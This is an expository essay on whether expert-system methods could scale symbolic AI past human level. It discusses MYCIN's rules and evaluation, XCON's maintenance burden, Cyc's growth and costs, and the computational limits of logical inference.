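# The likelihood that symbolic AI could scale past human level by expert-system methods

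## What the question asks and how an expert system works

Symbolic artificial intelligence programs store knowledge as explicit, human-readable symbols and work on them using logic, rules and search. A person can open the stored knowledge, find the line that links one fact to another, and change it. This approach dominated AI research from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s. The philosopher John Haugeland nicknamed it "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI, in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. Its first commercial success was the expert system, a program that applies if-then rules taken from specialists to cases in one field.

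By the end of the 1970s, at least one expert system could match specialists at a difficult medical task. The question is how likely it is that the same methods, with more rules, more fields and faster computers, could produce a system that reaches human level and then passes it. "Human level" here means matching skilled people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A program that matches them at a single task has reached only narrow human level, and may still be far from matching them at the rest.

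### The hypothesis behind the hope

Haugeland coined the term GOFAI to examine two claims. The first is that people deal with things intelligently because they can think about them reasonably, including subconsciously. The second is that this thinking amounts to automatically manipulating symbols inside the head. If both are right, a machine that manipulates suitable symbols in a suitable way has everything intelligence requires.

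The best-known statement of the idea comes from Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. The lecture defines a physical symbol system as a machine that contains physical patterns called symbols, which combine into structures called expressions. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the machine, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Some expressions designate processes, which the machine can carry out. Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any such system, if large enough, "can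 be organized further to exhibit general intelligence". General intelligent action has the same scope as human action, which means that in any real situation the system can behave in ways that suit its ends and adapt to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical claim, like the germ theory of disease, and granted that it could be false. Only the sufficiency half matters for expert systems, and it is a weaker claim than it seems. Newell and Simon point out that the systems they define closely resemble all general-purpose computers. The hard part is covered by the words "organized further", which don't specify who does the organizing, how long it takes, or whether rules collected from specialists are the right material for it. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis in full and still give expert systems no chance of reaching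 human level, and a failure of expert systems would not refute it.

### Inside MYCIN

MYCIN is a good expert system to study because its builders described in detail how it works. A group at Stanford University developed it in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. The work became the dissertation of Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, who worked with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the pharmacologist Stanley Cohen. The project's history, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, sets three requirements for an expert system: it should give expert-level solutions to complex problems, be understandable, and take in new knowledge easily.

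An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base stores facts and rules, and the inference engine applies the rules to the facts to reach conclusions. Knowledge engineering is the work of drawing knowledge out of people and writing it into the knowledge base as facts and rules. MYCIN's builders kept the medical knowledge strictly separate from the engine, and later packaged the engine as EMYCIN so that others could fill it with rules from other fields. The hope of scaling comes from this separation, because if the engine is general, ability should grow with the number of rules. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and about 500 by 1978.

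A typical rule is rule 36, which van Melle prints in code and in English in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. If an organism is gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. (The gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two large groups.) Each fact the rule works on consists of an object, an attribute and a value, such as "the site of culture 2 is the throat", with a number for how certain it is.

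The engine uses such rules by backward chaining. It starts from the conclusion it has to reach and looks for rules that would establish it. It then looks for rules that would establish the conditions of those rules, and so on until it reaches something only the doctor can supply. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe traces the opening of a consultation, which runs roughly as follows.

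1. The top rule is that if some organism requires treatment, the program should list the drugs that may work and pick the best. So the engine has to settle whether any organism requires treatment.
2. Another rule makes treatment necessary for organisms associated with significant disease. The program asks the doctor whether any cultures have grown organisms, and takes up each organism in turn.
3. Five rules bear on whether an organism is significant. According to one of them it probably is, if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile.
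4. To apply that rule the engine needs the site of the culture. No rule in the knowledge base leads to a conclusion about sites, so a question appears on the doctor's terminal: from what site did the specimen come?
5. The doctor types "blood". Blood is normally sterile, the condition holds, and the conclusion passes back up the chain.

Forward chaining would start with the facts and draw whatever followed from them. Working backward instead keeps the consultation focused, because the program asks most of its questions only when a rule needs the answer. It asks the doctor for laboratory results first and infers them only if the doctor does not know. For matters of judgement, such as whether an organism is a mere contaminant, it tries its rules first. If the doctor answers "unknown", the engine skips the rule. It also ignores any rule whose conditions mention something it is already trying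 to establish, because circular rules would otherwise run forever.

Whenever the program asks a question, the doctor can type WHY to see the rule it is trying to apply. Typing WHY again shows the rule that called for that one, and so on up the chain. This works because the program shows the doctor the same rules it uses to produce its advice.

### Certainty factors

Medicine rarely permits flat conclusions, so every fact and nearly every rule in MYCIN carries a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). The arithmetic has three steps. The engine takes the least certain of a rule's conditions as the certainty of the whole set. It multiplies that by the strength of the rule. If a second rule supports the same conclusion, it combines the two results by the formula

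CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1).

If a rule of strength 0.8 has three conditions that hold with certainty 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, it contributes the lowest certainty times its strength, or 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If two rules support the same organism with certainty 0.6 and 0.5, the first leaves a gap of 0.4 to full certainty and the second closes half of it, giving 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The order of the two rules doesn't affect the result. Any conclusion with a final certainty of 0.2 or below counts as unknown.

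The builders openly acknowledged the weaknesses of this scheme, several of which matter for scaling. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a later chapter from the project, shows that the total approaches 1 very quickly as supporting rules are added. By the formula, ten rules of 0.3 each give 0.97. The original program subtracted the evidence against a hypothesis, so eight or nine supporting rules could bring a hypothesis to 0.999 and a single contrary rule of 0.8 would reduce it to 0.199, which counts as unknown. William van Melle fixed this by dividing the difference by one minus the smaller of the two numbers, which gives more than 0.99 in the same case. Certainty also falls along a chain of rules, so three steps with strengths of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 leave it just under 0.2, even if the starting fact is certain.

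David Heckerman showed in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* that the original definition of certainty factors contradicts the functions that combine them. There are many ways to reinterpret the factors as probabilities, but they all assume that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Symptoms with a common cause often violate this assumption, and two rules that rely on nearly the same symptom will then count it twice.

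MYCIN's recommendations depended mostly on the content of its rules and little on the exact strengths assigned to them. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding all the rule strengths to coarser scales. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, rounding to steps of 0.2 changed the list of suspected organisms in three cases and the recommended treatment in none. Even when the only values left were 0, 0.5 and 1, the treatment stayed the same in seven of the ten cases. The chapter explains that MYCIN's chains of inference were short, that often only one rule bore on a conclusion, and that one drug covers many organisms. But MYCIN had only 500 rules and dealt only with infectious disease. A system that covered most of what people know would not necessarily have such short chains, or answers that changed so little when the rule strengths were imprecise.

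The same chapter reprints an argument from February 1976 about whether the rules were independent. The physician Victor Yu was then writing the meningitis rules, and he gave many of them strengths such as 0.05 or 0.1, too weak to establish anything alone, expecting them to add up correctly. Clancey objected that a rule ought to stand on its own, and that in this range a small change to one number could decide whether other rules fired. Jan Aikins, another member of the group, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without hurting the system's performance. The rounding experiment answers part of Clancey's worry but not Aikins's, because nobody in that experiment added a rule.

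### The meningitis test

The group had already tested MYCIN on blood infections. The results were encouraging but hard to interpret, because the judges knew which advice came from the program and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. The second test, on meningitis, was much better designed. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979, describes it in full.

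A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, and no more than three could be viral. The researchers summarized each case up to the start of treatment and ran MYCIN on the summaries without modifying the program. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries, with any reference books they liked and no time limit. Their eight prescriptions, MYCIN's and the treatment the patient had actually received made ten for each case.

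Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on managing meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. These came in random order and in a standard format, and the judges did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. Each judge first wrote down their own treatment, then marked each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two marks as acceptable.

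| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority of judges (of 10) | Cases that left a treatable pathogen uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
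| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of eighty, and on the majority measure it tied with the actual treatment. The statistical test that Yu and colleagues report (p < 0.01) rejects the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good, but it does not establish that MYCIN was better than the best specialist. The study is best read as showing that MYCIN was as good as the specialists.

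The judges disagreed with one another, and the five faculty members averaged only 55.5%, so MYCIN's 65% does not mean that it was wrong a third of the time. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it prescribed penicillin alone, as did four of the eight judges. In every case, MYCIN chose drugs that would have worked against the organism eventually found. So did the doctors who had treated the patients, but they used broader combinations. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

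This is good evidence that a few hundred hand-written rules can reach narrow human level on a task that takes physicians years to learn. Yu and colleagues attribute the result to the program's knowledge base, which covers meningitis more comprehensively than most physicians' knowledge does, and to the program never forgetting a rare disease. They concede that ten cases is a small sample, but add that several hundred further cases confirmed the program's competence.

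The test is weaker evidence of general ability, because people had done so much of the work before the program started. All ten patients had infectious meningitis, so MYCIN never had to recognise a case outside its field. Physicians had already examined the patients and recorded the relevant findings. The program also did not have to understand ordinary medical prose. Shortliffe explains that if it had asked for a diagnosis outright, a doctor might have typed something like "a meningeal inflammation that is probably of infectious origin", which the program would have had to recognise as meningitis. The designers had it ask instead whether there was evidence of meningitis, yes or no. This was sensible engineering, but it left language understanding to the user. People also kept the knowledge base current by adding to it and correcting it. The study was done on paper, so it left open MYCIN's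 effect on patients, its cost, its legal position and its acceptability to doctors.

### How a learned system differs

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data, and today it is nearly always a neural network, a very large formula full of adjustable numbers. To build one for meningitis, engineers would collect many thousands of case records. They would run each record through the network, measure how far its output fell from the recorded answer, shift all the numbers slightly so as to reduce the error, and repeat. Nobody writes rule 36. If the finished network responds to the gram stain at all, that response lies spread over a great many numbers that no person chose, and there is no stored rule for a doctor to call up by typing WHY. In exchange, the engineers do not need to know how specialists reach their decisions. They need examples and computing power.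 (The presence of numbers is not what separates the two kinds of system. MYCIN was full of numbers, but a person had settled on each rule's strength, sometimes from published statistics and more often by judgement.)

### Three routes, and where they meet

The phrase "symbolic AI could reach human level" covers three proposals with very different prospects. People could write the knowledge base (the hand-written route), as they did for MYCIN and, on a far larger scale, for Cyc, a project to write down common sense. AI systems could write explicit rules or code that then runs without a neural network (the machine-written route). Or neural networks and symbolic parts could both work at run time (the hybrid or neurosymbolic route), as in AlphaGeometry, which pairs a language model with a geometric deduction engine.

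Whether a rule is hand-written or machine-written depends on where its content comes from. Van Melle describes a program the MYCIN group worked on that let a specialist state a rule in English and converted it into code. Such a rule is hand-written because the specialist supplied the medical knowledge, even though software produced the code. The same rule would be machine-written if a program had extracted it from hospital records, or if a language model had proposed it and a doctor had only approved it. The distinction matters because human labour limits the hand-written route but may not limit the machine-written one.

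A machine-written system needs a neural network only to write its rules, whereas a hybrid still needs one when it runs. Suppose a language model writes a medical knowledge base of a million rules. The system is machine-written if the rules handle cases just as well after engineers delete the model. It is a hybrid if the program has to call the model each time a case fits no rule.

A system with hand-written rules counts as a hybrid if it also uses a neural network at run time. Suppose MYCIN were given a camera on the microscope and a neural network to read the gram stain. It would then be a hybrid, even if all 500 of its rules stayed the same. Reading the slide could well be the harder part of the job, and classifying the system as hand-written would credit the rules with the network's work.

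The definition of a hybrid is also loose enough to include a language model that calls a calculator, or one that writes a short program and runs it. A high probability for hybrids could therefore be very weak evidence about rules, unless the symbolic part contributes substantially to the system's performance.

The hand-written route fully qualifies as using "techniques similar to those of expert systems". The machine-written route keeps the explicit rules and the inference engine but drops the knowledge engineering, so it runs like an expert system but is built differently. It is fair to count it if the product is a store of rules that a person could inspect one at a time, but less so the more the product looks like ordinary program code. Hybrids do not count. Haugeland also left them out of GOFAI, with good reason, because the question was whether symbol manipulation is enough by itself.

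### Control research

The probability matters outside the history of computing because it bears on control research, which aims to make AI systems do what their operators intend. "AI control" was a common name for this field in the mid-2010s, and most of it is now called alignment. Researchers have since also used "AI control" for safeguards meant to hold even if a model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its operators never intended. Control researchers in the older, broader sense have to choose methods based on the kind of system they expect to control. They can't apply a method that changes how a neural network trains to a program like MYCIN, or check a neural network with a method that reads explicit rules.

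## Writing the knowledge by hand

People wrote all 500 of MYCIN's rules by hand. How likely this method is to scale past human level therefore depends on how many rules a generally competent system would need, and how much work it would take to write them and keep them accurate.

### From interview to rule

In knowledge engineering, an engineer asks a specialist to talk through real cases and turns whatever the specialist seems to rely on into if-then rules. The engineer then runs the program on cases with known answers. When it gets one wrong, the two of them go back through the chain of rules until the specialist spots a bad or missing rule. The engineer fixes it, reruns the old cases to check that the program still gets them right, and goes on to the next case.

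Suppose a dermatologist tells an engineer that reddish spots and a fever suggest measles. The rule works well until a patient has spots caused by a new medicine. The dermatologist always asks about medicines first, but didn't mention it in the interviews because the habit is automatic. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, hold that corrections of this kind supply most of an expert system's rules, which is why engineers can't write the program in one pass from a specification. They estimate that many useful tasks need only 50 to 1,000 rules for competence, and that doubling that number will go much of the way to full expertise.

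Writing the rules is worth the effort because they can greatly narrow a search. Lenat and Feigenbaum cite DENDRAL, an early program that worked out the structure of molecules. For one compound, the limits of three-dimensional space alone left 42,867,912 candidate structures. Each further body of chemical knowledge shortened the list, and rules for interpreting one more kind of laboratory measurement reduced it to a single candidate.

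Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped build DENDRAL, called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck of the field. Engineers could reuse an inference engine, and computers got cheaper every year, but the interviews stayed slow. They required both an expert and an engineer, who were scarce, and little of what an engineer learned about meningitis helped with the next field. The rules also affect one another. Boer and Sileno write in *Anchoring Distributed Agency* that logic-based systems are hard to scale because they always have too little background knowledge to determine where each piece applies, so sooner or later they draw obviously silly conclusions.

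### What upkeep cost at Digital Equipment

XCON, at Digital Equipment Corporation, is the best-known expert system that paid for itself. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built the first version, called R1, in the late 1970s. Digital sold its VAX computers as lists of components, and the program checked whether an order was complete, added missing parts and worked out where everything went in the cabinets. It used forward chaining, starting from the order.

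R1 began with fewer than a thousand rules. In 1987 Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that it had about 6,200, and that roughly half of them changed each year. Digital therefore had to write or revise about 3,100 rules a year to keep the program competent at one task, which kept changing because the company kept bringing out new products. Even so, Barker and O'Connor estimated in 1989 that XCON and its sister programs brought Digital a net return of more than $40 million a year.

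Maintenance limits how large a knowledge base can grow. If a team can write or revise C rules a year, and a fraction t of the rules goes out of date each year, the knowledge base stops growing at C/t rules, because repairs then take up all the team's time. If half the rules change every year, the limit is only twice the team's annual output. Most common-sense knowledge, such as the fact that horses have heads, changes far more slowly than a computer catalogue. But a system at human level would also need specialist knowledge, which goes out of date quickly.

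### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought the remedy for the bottleneck was a very large amount of knowledge that no specialist would think to mention. Expert systems were brittle, meaning they failed abruptly outside their field. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine a skin-disease program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body. People avoid such mistakes because they fall back on general knowledge, so Lenat proposed to write that knowledge down once, for every later program to use. In 1984 he started the Cyc project at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas.

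In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) set out the original plan to encode a one-volume desk encyclopedia, together with everything its writers assumed readers already knew. They estimated that its 30,000 or so articles fell into about 400 types, so an article could be entered fairly easily by copying and editing another of its type. The first big milestone was to encode one article of each type, by which time they expected to have about 10,000 frames (records for single concepts, with slots for their properties). Most articles were a paragraph long, and the plan allowed a paragraph per person per day, or about 150 person-years in total. They expected the whole project to take roughly a decade.

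The first article the team encoded was three sentences about coke, the fuel. They quickly put its stated facts into a frame, but "hard" caused trouble. Coke is hard compared with coal and soft compared with diamond, so they had to invent slots for relative properties. Then they listed what the article left unsaid, including that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke, that a process such as heating starts at one time and stops at another, and that nobody would run an industrial process unless its products or effects were worth more than what went in. The article on grebes, a family of water birds, was no easier. "Grebes have small wings" could mean six different things, depending on whether one compares the wings with a metre stick, with the bird's other parts or with the wings of other water birds, and the team gave each meaning its own kind of slot.

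Lenat and colleagues expected this extra work to decrease. In the autumn of 1985, an average article still required dozens of new common-sense frames. They guessed that after a few thousand articles, the number would settle at about one new frame for every ten articles.

Cyc's staff used much the same method for four decades. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how they picked random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse. If "roof" replaces "head", "its" refers to the barn. So Cyc has to know that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but no heads. The person entering this would make it as general as they could while keeping it true by default, perhaps "animals have heads", and then add that an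 animal has one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another animal.

Good generalisations save a lot of work. It would take on the order of a hundred million rules to tell Cyc that no moose is a mouse, and so on for each pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Cyc's team instead loaded the biological classification and added one rule: if neither of two groups falls under the other, assume they have no members in common.

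Cyc's builders also gave up on certainty factors. Lenat recalls in *CYC* (1995) that each assertion originally had a number for its certainty. Dozens of people were making up these numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The scheme became unmanageable because engineers adjusted the fourth or fifth decimal place to let one rule beat another. Cyc now treats most assertions as true by default within a stated context and weighs arguments for and against a conclusion. MYCIN had worked with rough numbers, but on a far smaller scale.

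### Forecasts and counts

In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), Lenat reported about half a million entries and expected about five million by mid-1990 and fifty million by the end of 1994. In his 1995 article, he counted about a million hand-written axioms, which took a "person-century" of work. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the project had moved from frames to a richer logical language, but that change cannot explain so large a shortfall. Lenat also warned that the exact count matters little, because one general rule can replace a million specific ones.

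Estimates of how much knowledge Cyc would need rose. In *CYC-O*, a WIRED interview from before 1997, the interviewer said Lenat had first thought a million rules would be enough, then two million, then four million. Lenat replied that the team had drastically underestimated how ambiguous people are, and that it needed to add 20 to 40 million more things over the next decade.

The project moved into a company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reports 15 million rules. By 2021 Cycorp was advertising "tens of millions" (*Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform*, 2021), and in 2023 Lenat and Marcus gave the same range and put the effort at 2,000 person-years. Yuxi Liu, who wrote a history of the project from archives, puts the total at about 30 million assertions and $200 million, in a summary quoted in mjtsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025).

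Customers bought Cyc for more modest uses than general intelligence. In 1995 Lenat listed applications such as linking databases and catching absurd records, such as one showing an employee hired before birth. By 2016 Goldman Sachs had used Cyc to monitor its computer infrastructure, and the Cleveland Clinic had tried it in medical research. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes work with banks on detecting insider trading. Cyc had flagged one possible case because an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, from which it inferred that they knew each other. For each new customer, however, Cycorp's staff still interviewed specialists and read documents, much as knowledge engineers had done in the 1970s.

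### The arithmetic of common sense

A million axioms in 100 person-years is 10,000 per person-year. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is one every twelve minutes, including time spent on design, checking and discarded work. Thirty million in 2,000 person-years is 15,000 per person-year, or one every eight minutes. So the average rate rose by only about half in 28 years, even though the 1995 figure includes the time spent inventing the language and tools. Liu's totals also imply a cost of about $100,000 per person-year, or just under $7 per assertion.

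The total effort is the number of axioms divided by the yearly rate. The table uses both rates and a team of 50, about the size Lenat and Marcus give for the project.

| Axioms that common sense is assumed to need | Person-years | Cost at $100,000 per person-year | Years for a team of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 67–100 | $7–10 million | 1.3–2 |
| 10 million | 670–1,000 | $67–100 million | 13–20 |
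| 100 million | 6,700–10,000 | $0.67–1 billion | 130–200 |
| 1 billion | 67,000–100,000 | $6.7–10 billion | 1,300–2,000 |

Nobody knows which row is right, and the answer varies a thousandfold depending on the row. Cyc already has more axioms than the number in the second row but hasn't reached general competence, so the first two rows look too low, at least for axioms of the kind Cyc's staff wrote.

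Time is a bigger obstacle than money, since a government or a large company could pay for any row of the table. The 1985 plan relied on eventually hiring many lightly trained people to enter knowledge, and warned that continued failure to make good use of them could be fatal to the project. According to Lenat and Marcus, when Cycorp experimented with larger teams, total output generally fell because the work lost coherence and the chains of reporting grew longer. If that is true of this kind of work in general, one team would need more than a thousand years to write a billion axioms. Separate teams could divide the subject matter, but someone would then have to reconcile their vocabularies.

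Upkeep also limits how large the knowledge base can grow. Fifty people working at the higher rate write 750,000 axioms a year. If revising an axiom takes as much work as writing one, and 2.5% of the axioms go out of date each year, the knowledge base stops growing at 30 million axioms, because revisions then take up all of their time. If 1% go out of date each year, it stops growing at 75 million.

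### The critical-mass argument

Lenat never planned to write everything by hand. Before Cyc he had built AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematical concepts, and Eurisko, which also looked for new rules of thumb to guide its own search. Wolfram (2023) points out in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that AM's kind of task is difficult because a machine can easily generate endless true theorems but has no easy way to tell which ones people would find interesting. Lenat concluded that such programs stopped making progress because they had so little knowledge.

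1. Competence at a hard task comes mainly from knowledge about that task. Lenat and Feigenbaum add a stronger hypothesis, that intelligence requires no sophisticated reasoning method still to be discovered.
2. In unexpected situations people fall back on general knowledge and on analogies with distant fields, so a flexible program needs breadth.
3. The general knowledge that adults share is small enough for a team to write down. In 1987 the estimate was many hundreds of thousands of things, perhaps a few million.
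4. People learn at the edge of what they already know, so the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. Reading especially depends on this. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", only knowledge of police and demonstrators tells the reader who "they" are.
5. There is therefore a size beyond which it costs less to let the system learn from texts than to go on writing axioms for it.

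The first four premises could all be true and the fifth false, because learning could get faster without ever becoming efficient enough to overtake the engineers. To pass human level, a system would also have to keep learning after it had read what people have written. In 1989 Lenat expected the crossover around the end of 1994. He joked that the answer to the question in his title might be "September 1, 1994", ten years after the project began.

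The economist Robin Hanson defended Cyc in "I Heart CYC", a December 2008 post on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He argued that the many people in AI who admired Eurisko should take seriously the lesson its author drew from it, that architecture is overrated and AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know little. On this view, researchers had been too willing to start each project from scratch, and it was reasonable to write knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself.

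Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wrote for the same blog, replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. As a test, he proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but he argued that Cyc would be left with only some counting and simple logic, because the meaning of a symbol such as "horse" had been in the heads of the people reading it. He added that Cyc lacked much else that a mind needs, including probabilistic reasoning and any way to sense or act. Hanson answered that the same test would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation, which plainly does depend on knowledge.

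Yudkowsky's test proves less than he wanted. Cyc would make the same deductions after the renaming, since its inference engine never uses the English spelling of a name. The renaming would weaken the link between those deductions and the world, but an engineer can partly restore that link by connecting symbols to the columns of a database. Language models also pose a problem for his argument. They receive words as arbitrary numbers, and consistently renumbering the whole training text would make no real difference to what they learn. Symbols with no built-in meaning can evidently support a great deal of competence if there are enough connections among them. That supports Hanson on the principle, but it doesn't show that people could write enough of those connections by hand.

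### Project Halo

A test funded by Vulcan, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, gave Cyc a chance to show how useful its broad knowledge was. In 2003 three teams, from the research institute SRI International, Cycorp and the German firm Ontoprise, had four months to encode about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The organisers then gave the programs questions the teams had not seen, in the style of the Advanced Placement exam, which American school students take for college credit. Chemists graded both the answers and the explanations.

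In *AI Magazine* in 2004, Friedland and colleagues judged all three systems comparable to the median human candidate. This was a real success for explicit rules, since the questions were new and required several steps of reasoning. But people first translated each question from English into the system's formal language, just as doctors had prepared MYCIN's cases.

Encoding the chemistry cost roughly $10,000 a page. At that rate, a thousand-page textbook would cost $10 million. At Cyc's average labour cost, $10,000 would pay for about 25 working days, whereas the 1985 plan had allowed a day per paragraph. Many of the failures came from the modelling. The encoders were specialists in logic, not chemistry, so they left things out or represented them wrongly. This is Feigenbaum's bottleneck again, and in a favourable case, since the knowledge in a textbook is already in words.

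Cycorp entered the contest with a far larger base of general knowledge than its rivals but did not win. Chemistry problems may require little common sense, and one contest among three teams can't settle whether a large knowledge base makes new knowledge much easier to add. Still, if it does, this contest was a good opportunity for the advantage to show.

### Cyc's record against the premises

DENDRAL, MYCIN and XCON all suggest that competence within narrow fields comes mainly from knowledge. The stronger hypothesis about reasoning has less support, because Cyc came to use more than 1,100 specialised reasoners to answer in reasonable time. Lenat and Feigenbaum could say that reasoning methods are themselves a kind of knowledge, but then the knowledge to be written by hand includes many algorithms as well as the axioms.

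Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted in 1987 that they had less hard evidence for the value of breadth, and Cyc supplied surprisingly little more. The insider-trading case illustrates well how an everyday fact can be useful in a specialised field, but it is a single case and doesn't show how often Cyc's millions of other axioms made a difference.

Estimates of the size of common sense kept rising, which is a bad sign. The 1985 plan also raised the risk that the knowledge base would become too tangled to extend, but this did not happen. In 1989 Lenat reported that each new fact took less and less work to enter, and the rate of 15,000 axioms per person-year suggests that the effort did not rise later. Large hand-written knowledge bases are possible, but Cyc's team never reached a point where they had written enough.

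Lenat was right that reading takes a great deal of background knowledge, but wrong that people would have to supply it by hand. In 1995 he wrote that language understanding and machine learning would "probably never scale up" on their own. Language models now routinely handle sentences like the one about the demonstrators, using background knowledge they learned from text without starting from a store of axioms.

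The evidence counts most against the crossover, the point at which Cyc would begin to learn mostly for itself. The predicted date of 1994 passed, and in 1995 Lenat wrote that the project was moving towards the transition and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. In 2023 he and Marcus still described people checking each axiom by hand before it went in, even with software to speed up the work. If the crossover had happened, the number of axioms per person-year should have risen sharply, but it rose by about half in 28 years. A defender can say that the threshold is higher, at 100 million axioms or a billion. Cyc's record can't rule that out, but the argument would then lose much of its appeal, which was that a modest team could reach the threshold within a decade or so.

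Cycorp has carried on since Lenat died in 2023. *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, written thirty years after his 1995 article, describes the project as continuing and still treats the need for something like it as an open question. Lenat's last proposal had already moved away from writing the knowledge by hand. In the paper with Marcus, dated a month before his death, he argued that any trustworthy general AI would have to be a hybrid of a system like Cyc and a language model.

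## Reasoning over a very large knowledge base

Even if a team finished writing the knowledge base, the inference engine would have to find the few axioms relevant to each question among perhaps a billion. That search can get slower as the team adds more axioms.

### How chains multiply

An inference engine that links rules into a chain must choose which rule to apply at each step. If 100 rules apply at every step, there are 100 one-step chains, 10,000 two-step chains and 10^12 six-step chains. A computer that tries a million chains a second would need eleven and a half days to try all the six-step chains and more than three years for the seven-step chains. If new knowledge raises the number of applicable rules from 100 to 200, the six-step search takes 64 times as long. Faster hardware helps little, because a computer 100 times as fast can search only one step further in the same time.

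These figures assume blind search. A good engine works backward from the question, stores what it has already established and uses an index to skip rules about other subjects. Some rules also shorten the search, as DENDRAL's did by eliminating candidate molecules, but many common-sense axioms lead to new conclusions without eliminating any candidates. According to Lenat and Marcus, one step of reasoning from everything in Cyc could produce tens of billions of conclusions, and a few more steps could produce trillions of trillions. Cyc can work out one of these, the number of thumbs that Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had, almost instantly on a laptop, but only because it doesn't derive the others first.

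### The limits of a general reasoner

Better search methods help, but logicians proved in 1936 that no method for reasoning in first-order logic can be both complete and reliable. First-order logic is the standard formal language for statements about objects and their relations, with precise versions of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, explain why this language appeals to designers. A knowledge base written in it implies an answer exactly when a certain longer sentence is a theorem, so a single theorem-proving program could in principle handle every question.

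Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently that no procedure can correctly decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is a theorem. If the sentence is a theorem, a systematic search will eventually find a proof. If it isn't, the search may run forever, and there is no general way to tell whether a search still running will ever end. Suppose a knowledge base contains the facts that Ann is a person and that every person has a mother who is also a person, and a user asks whether Ann is a pilot. The inference engine can infer that Ann has a mother, that her mother has a mother, and so on, without ever answering the question. A programmer could easily patch this loop, but no set of patches will cover every case.

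Designers can instead use a simpler language that leaves out "every" and "some". A program can then always reach an answer, but the time it needs may grow exponentially. Brachman and Levesque (2005) point out in their lecture slides that thirty facts of the form "A or B" leave 2^30 combinations to consider, or about a billion.

Levesque and Brachman's 1985 paper describes a trade-off between how much a language can express and how fast a program can reason in it. They write that the power of first-order logic determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid". A map can't show that a river passes through one of two distant towns without showing which. A university database likewise lists every course, so a program can find the number of computer science courses by counting rows.

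Suppose a database lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373. A clerk then learns that csc148 or csc149, or both, also belong to the department, and that csc373 is its only course with an odd number. The department now has three courses, because csc149 can't belong and so csc148 must. But a program can no longer get that answer by counting the listed courses, and a standard database has no way to store the clerk's two facts.

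A very small addition to a language can make reasoning in it much harder. Levesque and Brachman studied a small language for descriptions such as "a person whose friends are all doctors", in which the program has to decide whether one description covers another. In the basic version, the work grows at most with the square of the descriptions' length. Adding one operator, which narrows a relation (for example, from "friend" to "male friend"), made the task as hard as a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

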